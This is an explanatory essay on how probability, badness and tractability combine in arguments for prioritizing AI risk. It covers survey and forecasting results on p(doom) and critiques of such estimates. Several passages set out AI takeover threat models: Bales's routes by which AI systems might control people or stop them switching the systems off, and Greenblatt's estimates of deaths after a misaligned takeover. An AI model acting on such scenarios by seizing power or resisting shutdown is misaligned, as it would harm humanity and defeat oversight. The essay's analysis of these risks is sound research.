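# How likely, how bad and how preventable: three questions in arguments for prioritizing AI risk

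## The three questions and how they combine

"AI could kill us all, so it must be a priority" is a common short form of the case for spending money, careers and political effort on preventing an AI catastrophe. The sentence contains three claims. "Could" is about probability, and a priority needs more than a bare possibility. "Kill us all" is about how bad the outcome would be, which the speaker expects everyone to agree on. "So it must be a priority" adds that people can do something about the danger, and that an extra dollar or year of work does more good there than elsewhere. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks that AI has a one in five chance of ending humanity, and that nothing anyone does will change those odds, has no reason to fund attempts to change them.

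### Probability, badness and tractability

Probability is how likely a stated outcome is, by a stated date and under stated assumptions about what people do. All three parts matter when interpreting a well-known estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on threats to humanity's future. He puts the risk from AI at about 10%, and explained why in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within a century by a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses its potential. But he added that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk, since even a system that went badly wrong might keep people around. Anyone who quotes his figure as a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone is therefore describing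 a different outcome. People can easily make the same mistake with p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, because they usually give the number without the outcome, the date or the assumptions.

Badness is how much worse an outcome is than some alternative, by a stated moral standard. For example, everyone now alive will die eventually, so extinction would deprive them of the years they would otherwise have had. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines the value of humanity's future as the difference in value that immediate, painless extinction would make. Because this measure compares two worlds, it doesn't require deciding what counts as zero value.

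Tractability is how much an extra unit of effort, such as a million dollars or a year of one person's work, changes the probability or badness of an outcome. It depends partly on neglectedness, which is how little effort already goes into the problem.

### What a project is worth

A project that affects the future changes the chances of various outcomes. Its value is the sum, over all the outcomes, of the change in each outcome's probability times that outcome's value:

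value of the project = Δp₁ × v₁ + Δp₂ × v₂ + … + Δpₙ × vₙ

The changes in probability add up to zero, because the other outcomes must gain whatever probability one outcome loses. The formula also covers a project that only makes a catastrophe milder, because such a project moves probability from a worse outcome to a less bad one.

Now suppose there are just two outcomes, a catastrophe and a good future, and let Δp be the amount by which the project lowers the chance of catastrophe. The good future gains exactly what the catastrophe loses, and the sum shrinks to

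value of the project = Δp × D

where D is the badness of the catastrophe, the gap in value between the two outcomes.

The probability of catastrophe, p, does not appear, but it sets a ceiling, since no project can remove more risk than there is. Below that ceiling, p is little guide to how much risk a project would remove. Suppose two people both put p at 50%. One thinks that alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, will prove either so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that the risk is 99%, and she considers the two cases equally likely. More work would change little in either case. The other thinks alignment is moderately difficult and that the result depends on how hard people try. They should therefore give a donor quite different advice, despite agreeing on p.

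Δp can also be negative. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from outside AI. Scared Straight, an American programme, showed young offenders life in jail to frighten them out of crime. They committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar young people who had not taken part improved more. One estimate put the harm at over $200 for each dollar spent. AI safety work could also backfire, for instance if a technique made a dangerous system look fit for release. For a one-off event such as extinction, there is no comparison group to reveal the mistake.

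Someone who gives a lower estimate for one of the three quantities can give higher estimates for the other two. In a made-up case, person A thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly likely. Person B thinks it is unlikely, but judges it ten times as bad as A does and has more confidence in the project proposed to prevent it.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe, p | 20% | 1% |
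| Share of the risk the project removes | 0.1% | 1% |
| Δp (p × share removed) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Badness, D | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the project, Δp × D | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

B's probability is a twentieth of A's, but B has five times as much reason to act. If B raised p to 20%, matching A, the value B puts on the project would rise to 0.02, a hundred times A's figure. They would then agree about the probability but disagree more about what to do.

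Whether the project is a priority also depends on its cost and on what the same money would achieve elsewhere. This comparison helps interpret Ord's remark in the 80,000 Hours interview that a critic who put the AI risk at 2% instead of 10% should act much as he does. With everything else fixed, a fivefold drop in p makes a project a fifth as valuable. That changes the decision only if the project was less than five times as good as the next best use of the money.

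### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors and career advisers often do a version of this sum under another name. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. A more exact version, developed with staff at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where importance goes by "scale" and tractability by "solvability". The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the three factors out as ratios:

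- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness. The result is the good done per extra dollar.

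If a problem carries a 10% risk of extinction and has 1,000 people working on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it, then the doubling would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. One extra person would contribute a thousandth of that reduction, about 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million. The scoring tables from 80,000 Hours give the same answer, though the organization calls its conversions from scores into impact extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

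The framework defines "tractability" more narrowly than the earlier definition, as progress per percentage increase in resources. Multiplying this by neglectedness gives the effect of one added unit of effort. Neglectedness is a separate factor because returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours estimates that if one of two equally large problems receives ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder.

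"Importance" combines probability and badness. The 80,000 Hours table scores the scale of a problem by the percentage points of extinction risk that solving it would remove, so a 10% risk of extinction counts as ten times as important as a 1% risk. Ord likewise told 80,000 Hours that, for existential risks, importance "is like the amount of risk". Using probability alone has a sound basis when one person ranks existential risks against each other. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a forum challenge wrote about a chapter of Ord's book, explains that these risks all have a similar downside, so the ratio of their probabilities approximates the ratio of what it is worth to remove them.

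Badness no longer cancels out when the comparison is between AI and malaria, or between two people with different values. The comparison then requires a common scale, and the 80,000 Hours table gives one percentage point of extinction risk the same score as a billion years of healthy life saved each year. That is a judgement about badness, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to people's values. So if one person rates AI risk as more "important" than another does, we can't tell from the word whether they disagree about how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

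The same critique complains that Ord spends much of his book on probabilities and hardly any on tractability. His default rule is that, when nobody knows which risks are more tractable, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total, so p alone determines the allocation. The critics answer that some risks differ in tractability even at first sight. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, for example, while nobody has a precise account of how an AI disaster would unfold. The post on the 100-fold range offers Ord some support. It argues that causes can easily differ 300-fold in scale, but that calling one cause 100 times as tractable as another is a very strong claim. It allows exceptions, including causes with no feasible plan of attack, and deep pessimists about alignment think AI is one of these, so the general argument can't settle the case of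 AI.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Much of this literature is about existential catastrophe, a category wider than extinction. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, originally defined a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version, which Greaves quotes, refers to premature extinction and to life's potential for "desirable future development". Ord's shorter definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *The precipice* (2020) lists three forms it could take: a world without humans, a world where civilization has collapsed for good, and a world with civilization intact but stuck in a terrible state.

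These definitions allow for existential catastrophes that kill no one, and they don't always count the end of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe. Ord writes that his focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude successors to our species (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), he spoke of "humanity or our rightful heirs" and said the heirs might be digital, so long as they could fulfil the potential that humans have. Greaves agrees that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient.

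How bad extinction would be depends heavily on one's moral theory, and two families of views come up often. According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. A future that could hold trillions of happy lives is then worth vastly more than the lives of the eight billion people alive now, and losing it is by far the worst part of extinction. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is still terrible for those it kills, but people who never come into existence lose nothing, so D is far smaller. Greaves also mentions views that give relieving suffering far more weight than happiness, and writers who think human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

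A smaller D may still justify a good deal of prevention. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to how their actions affect the far future. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because it also implies cutting existential risk even when that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

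The moral view can matter even more when there are more than two outcomes. In *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard objects that people use "doom" for both the death of everyone and a future in which everybody lives well but humanity misses 99.99% of the value that a total utilitarian hoped for. If a good future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, a total utilitarian gives this comfortable future 0.01, while someone with a person-affecting view gives it perhaps 90. A project that moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the comfortable future is then worth 0.0001 to the total utilitarian and 0.9 to the other person. Someone who counted both futures as doom would see no change in the probability of doom and conclude that the project does nothing.

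### How the questions leak into each other

The three quantities are hard to keep apart. Tractability and probability are the first to overlap, because every forecast of an AI catastrophe includes a guess about what people will do to avoid one. Ord noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that the danger may shrink as it becomes more obvious, because one would hope that nobody would switch on a system that was clearly going to end in disaster. He did not put much weight on this. Countries built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do, and if opinions about a risky system vary, the people who think the risk is small are the ones who will go ahead. Both arguments are predictions about behaviour, and both affect the final probability estimate.

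This makes low forecasts easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% because she expects thousands of people to work on safety, and would put it at 15% if they all stopped. Her 5% forecast is not a reason for them to stop. The ten-point difference also doesn't show how much one more researcher would reduce the risk, which is what a donor needs to know.

People's values can affect the probability they give for a catastrophe, because values can affect what they count as one. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the future. Both expect a 10% chance that conscious, flourishing AI systems replace humanity, and a further 5% chance that humans die out and nothing of value follows. If "catastrophe" means human extinction, both will say 15%, but they will disagree about how bad the larger part of it is. If it means the loss of most of the future's value, the one who welcomes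 such successors will say 5% and the other may say 15%. Their moral disagreement then looks like a disagreement about forecasting. Greaves notes in a footnote that people with different values will either agree on which events are catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad catastrophes are and disagree about which events count. She thinks neither is clearly better for discussion.

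Probability can also enter into the judgment of how bad an event is. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. A good future is still possible, so humanity's potential has survived if "potential" literally means the best future still open. Greaves thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each is. She suggests 90% as the fraction, and would accept 50%.

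On that definition, the badness of an AI takeover is an average over what might happen afterwards, including recovery and the new rulers turning out to be benign. An estimate can account for the benign cases in D, by averaging over every takeover, or leave them out of p, as Ord does when he counts only the cases where humanity loses control "in a negative way". Either method works, but using both discounts the risk twice for the same benign cases.

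### When a disagreement dissolves and when it sharpens

A disagreement is only apparent if the parties were answering different questions and each could accept the other's answer. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone does not contradict someone who sees a 30% chance that humanity loses control of its future. They may still want different policies, but those two estimates would not explain why.

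A disagreement becomes clearer when it is narrowed to one specific claim. For example, two people might both expect a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and agree on how bad it would be, yet one of them still declines to fund alignment research. Their remaining disagreement is about whether more researchers would change the odds. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. The record of past research is relevant to it, but another argument about the probability of extinction would not be. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, effective altruists tend to choose causes by importance, while their disagreements within a cause tend to be about tractability and "can get vicious".

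People seldom sort their own remarks this way, so assigning a remark to one of the three questions is an interpretation that the speaker may reject. Sometimes the remaining dispute is about the formula for combining the answers. Person A and Person B could each change their minds about how likely a catastrophe is (p) without changing their minds about how bad it would be (D). But in a model by the philosopher David Thorstad the two are linked, because high risk in later centuries shortens the future that prevention today would save.

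## What a 25% risk means: a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulls the mean above the median.

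The question specifies a date, which makes it better than most requests for a p(doom). But it joins two outcomes with an "or" and leaves "disempowerment" undefined. Because it doesn't mention AI, a nuclear war that ended humanity would also count. It also leaves open what people will do to avoid either outcome.

### Different readings of the same question

Respondents' comments show that they interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another counted only futures where humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of those values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make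 the future bad. A fourth thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the danger to come from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. This respondent also wondered how far most of us control our own time even now.

The third respondent's number would fall if they adopted the first one's definition, even if they still expected the same things to happen. The 25% is therefore a median of answers to several different questions. Half of this group put at least a one in four chance on something they were willing to call extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the median doesn't show how bad they thought it would be.

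Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things "disempowerment" can mean. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. In one of his cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity is largely disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what civilization does, yet people's daily lives may be excellent. A survey respondent could reasonably have counted that future as disempowerment or not.

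Bales also asks what would have to be true for powerful AI to leave humans powerless. He argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, because "power" can mean two things. "Power-to" is the capacity to get things done, and one party can gain it at nobody's expense. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and makes other people healthier. "Power-over" is control of someone else. The standard argument is that AI systems will seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument is about power-to, so it needs further steps to show that humans would be disempowered.

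One route is for an AI system to control humans, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. The system would have to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve the system's goals better than trade, which is far from certain when people can retaliate and may have AI systems of their own. The other route is for a system to take resources, which it could do without being in the Goldilocks zone. A system whose goals have no limit in scale or time might take the land, energy and materials that people live on, even if people posed no threat to it. A system built to advise on one stock trade in the next minute would have little reason to do this.

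Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether humans will be radically disempowered, among them that humans will fail to control the goals of such systems and will voluntarily hand them a lot of power. Disempowerment could happen even if some of the claims are false, and might not happen even if all are true. Bales thinks the existing arguments for the strongest claims are speculative. His paper is about how likely disempowerment is, and mostly leaves open whether it would be bad.

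### From takeover to extinction

Even a complete AI takeover might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power and asks how many people would die. He guesses that about 50% of the people now alive would die, averaged over the ways a takeover could go, and that literal extinction would be about 25% likely.

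Greenblatt argues that if the AI systems had no motive at all to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth on a scale that could boil the oceans. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually control. So a very slight motive could be enough, whether the AI itself cares a little or someone else gives it something in return for sparing us. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%, and the chance that it would fail to protect people even if it exists at about 20%, for instance because rival AI systems were racing each other and couldn't coordinate. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

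After some smaller adjustments, he gets a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. Most of the remaining ten percentage points come from AI systems that aim to kill people or change them beyond recognition without consent, and from killing during the takeover. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

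These numbers make it possible to break up a headline estimate. Below the published survey results, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about the consequences. That implies

chance of takeover × chance of extinction given takeover = 35% × 25% ≈ 9%

The same person could honestly give 35% or 9% as a p(doom), depending on whether "doom" means losing control or dying out.

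The 9% requires a takeover within ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes in the following 300 years. If AI systems took over in 2035 and the last humans died in 2200 as a result, the extinction would count toward his 25%. In the summit survey, which stopped at 2100, it would count as disempowerment but not as extinction. Greenblatt gives no such period for the 50% who die, and another commenter asked him for one. His definition of extinction excludes cases where people agree to have their brains scanned and run as software, or where humanity makes an informed choice to end.

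The 25% is disputed. One reader who replied to the notes put the chance that AI systems would have even a slight motive to spare us at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that training good enough to make a system care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover. On that view, extinction follows in at least 85% of takeovers, so a 35% chance of takeover means about a 30% chance of extinction. Another reader expected either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, and put expected deaths at around 89%.

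Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what people do on typical worldviews, because a takeover would disempower humanity and probably make the future much less good even if some people survived. This argument about how bad a takeover would be is most convincing for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future. On a person-affecting view, deaths are a much larger part of the harm, and a rise from 25% to 90% of people dying would more than triple the deaths.

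### Where the next resources should go

The summit organizers also asked whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", put more or fewer resources into various areas, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Misaligned AI takeover, the danger this community is best known for, averaged −0.14. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state built with AI, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more resources put into it. Work on improving the future if humanity survives averaged +0.51.

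The respondents' median risk estimate of 25% is consistent with their wanting slightly less effort on misaligned AI, because the first question was about the size of a danger and this one was about the effect of the next unit of effort. Suppose two outcomes are equally bad. The first has a 20% probability and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while the second has a 5% probability and 50 people. If doubling the staff would remove 1% of either risk, one more person would reduce the first by 0.0002 percentage points and the second by 0.001, so the next recruit would do five times as much good working on the smaller risk. One respondent explained that all the listed issues deserved much more support, so their answers mainly reflected which were most neglected.

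An average of −0.14 is also close to "no change", and people can think a problem is large and still consider its current share about right. In memos they wrote for the event, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding the field back. If so, an extra million dollars might do little even for a problem that everyone considers enormous.

Respondents could separately name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it. Some of the leading choices could also reduce the risk of a misaligned takeover, so a low score for that risk category does not necessarily mean respondents had lost interest in preventing it. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause in AI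 development listed separately, and would have given it "much more".

Respondents' views on resources for misaligned AI differed according to when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organizers defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median date given for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those who said later leaned substantially towards fewer and account for almost all of the negative average. People with later dates also tended to give lower risk estimates, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.25). The published results don't show why this group favored fewer resources. They may expect others to take up the problem in time, or think that work done now will be out of date by then.

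Several commenters doubted that the averages meant much. One objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, which the commenter guessed makes up about 30% of thinking about AI safety. The same commenter said the organizers had given attendees memos in which prominent members of that cluster urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and had then presented the poll as the view of the field's leaders. Another complained that a gathering this large mixes a few real thought leaders with many other people. The risk estimates also reflect selection, since people who see little danger rarely become AI safety leaders. AI researchers in general gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question.

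The organizer who replied accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook and that the memos and agenda could have had some influence, but thought the critic overstated that influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and memos about risks from aligned AI did well in those votes. Many people had probably filled in the survey before they read any memos. The organizer had already heard about disagreements over resources, which were part of the reason for running the survey.

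The phrase "on the current margin" is harder to defend. The first critic suspected that some attendees imagined the whole field growing and so voted for more of nearly everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. A −1 from the second group could reflect the same priorities as a +1 from the first. The gap between +0.78 and −0.14 is large enough to suggest a real preference for one area over the other, but the negative score is much weaker evidence that respondents want the work on misaligned AI to shrink.

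### A panel that fixes the event

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, avoids some of these problems by defining the event in advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, which defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about the state of AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's later post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also gives experts' figures that don't assume any scenario.

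| AI-related catastrophe, median expert | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Combining the scenarios requires a probability for each one, and the panel's published weights may not be probabilities. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best description of events. A panelist who was 99% sure that 30% of colleagues would pick "slow" should therefore have answered 30%, which is not a probability of slow progress.

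The panel's 5% and the summit's 25% cover different outcomes, so they don't show that the two groups disagree fivefold. A bloodless and permanent loss of control counts only towards the 25%, while a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, after which the world recovered, counts only towards the 5%. As a rough illustration, suppose that everything in the summit's 25% were an AI takeover and that half of those takeovers killed over a tenth of humanity within five years. The summit figure would then correspond to 12.5% on the panel's definition, not far from the panel's 10% for rapid progress. The "half" is an assumption, though Greenblatt's estimates make it a reasonable one to try. If it is about right, much of the remaining disagreement is over how fast AI will advance.

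Experts give much higher probabilities when the definition of catastrophe is looser. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as examples of catastrophic harm. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by 2030, assuming no new safeguards. So "experts see a 10% risk of AI catastrophe" could refer to that study, or to the LEAP panel's forecast of a much deadlier event by 2100.

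Using a fixed event also has a drawback. Someone who mainly fears disempowerment without mass death will find little about it in the LEAP table, however exact the figures are.

### Whether to quote p(doom) at all

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. The post set off a round of articles against p(doom). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", arguing that nobody has measured anything and that averaging baseless numbers only yields another baseless number. Shendruk quotes the outcome and period Hubinger gave, but a few lines later changes the period to "by 2030". Other estimates include no date at all. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026)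 points out that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI extinction at between one in five and one in three without saying by when.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this complaint to policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments have to set priorities, and don't spend much time on the threat of alien invasion, so a speculative risk needs better support than a forecaster's intuition. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the cardiologists are all estimating the same event, while AI researchers may define the outcome differently. But different definitions are unlikely to explain a spread as wide as the summit respondents' estimates, which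 ranged from 5% to 95%.

Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. He also notes that the usual test of a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, which is not much use when the prediction is that everyone dies.

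Forecasts of smaller disasters partly avoid this problem, because people will be alive to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes such forecasts from leading AI models, including some for harms far below its 10% threshold, and asks about AI-enabled disempowerment separately. In September 2026, the models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than double the human experts' 5%. A good record on small disasters would be some evidence of skill, but it could not show that the same forecasters were right about large ones.

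Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who think the danger is real. One objection, from an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that sharing estimates can make a group's average less accurate. If guests at a fair guess the number of beans in a jar independently, their errors tend to cancel out. If each guest adjusts towards the previous guess, the early errors spread through the whole set. People who constantly talk to each other about AI risk, as many summit attendees do, are like the guests who see earlier guesses. The essay recommends asking what evidence changed someone's mind, and by how much.

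It also objects that a bare probability treats the future as something to watch rather than influence. If someone's p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to slow down, the number sounds like a reason to relax. One commenter answered that the best and worst choices available to a single person would shift the total by less than 0.01 percentage points, so an unconditional number is accurate enough for an individual. That may be true, but a treaty would shift the total by more. Giving one number for present policies and another for a world that acts to reduce the risk would deal with most of this objection. A comment in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes a similar split, between doom under present conditions and doom overall.

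Defenders of p(doom) mostly accept that it is crude. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* says that the answer may carry only about one bit of information, namely whether someone's estimate is between 10% and 90% or far outside that range. He still finds this useful, because more than a third of his guests don't accept that range and their policy views often follow from that. Others point out that "I take the risk seriously" also implies a probability and is even vaguer. A climate scientist and an AI researcher might both call their risks "high", even if the AI researcher privately expects AI to kill his children. Asking for a number reveals that difference, and the questioner can always follow up by asking which outcome the number refers to and by when.

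This defence works for conversation, where the number is an opening question. It works less well for headlines and funding decisions, where nobody can ask the follow-up. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, starts instead from how much a project might change the probability. His example is a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He specifies that he means extinction and admits that he doesn't know how worried to be. He argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is correct only for a cut of 0.1 percentage points. If the risk were 10% and mathematicians removed a thousandth of it, the figure would be about 800,000. Gowers adds that the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably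 do far more.

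## Skeptics and worried experts compare forecasts

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement about AI risk, because people give very different probabilities even when they forecast the same event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, experts on threats to humanity took part alongside superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

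Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. So the institute ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer together.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe two groups of 11 people. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had suggested many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent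 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined that as extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive and the economy running.

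The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, though the discussions were not the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that leave some people alive, having become more hopeful about survival but not about humans staying in control.

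Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the gap. The subtitle of a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration". In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

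The skeptics' numbers may be very low partly because of how the question was asked. When the institute surveyed the public for the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities, but had no data on it.

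### Where the gap closes

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The skeptics' and worried experts' forecasts were also closer when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and well-being in the median country falling below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 at the time. The question covered harm from people misusing AI as well as from AI itself.

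| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points | 170 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 32 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points | 5 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Some of this agreement comes from how the questions are designed. A consistent forecaster can only raise their estimate when a question covers more outcomes or more time, and the skeptics had much more room to rise. If the question were whether AI would seriously harm anyone in the next thousand years, both groups would say nearly 100%, and we would learn nothing from their agreement. But the skeptics could have answered 2% instead of 30% and still been consistent, so their answer shows that they see a lot of danger that the original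 question left out.

Of the two changes to the question, widening the set of outcomes accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but it left the groups slightly further apart in percentage points. Lengthening the period brought them closer on both measures.

The wider set also includes some outcomes that are much worse than others. By 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction in the survey add up to about 0.06%, while their medians for very low well-being add up to 6.5%. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% and 3%. These sums are rough, because medians for separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total. So when participants forecast "a bad outcome from AI", the skeptics are mostly thinking of miserable societies, such as a global surveillance state, while the concerned group is mostly thinking of human extinction. A total utilitarian would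 consider extinction far worse if the surveillance state might eventually fall. Someone with a person-affecting view might think the two are much closer in badness.

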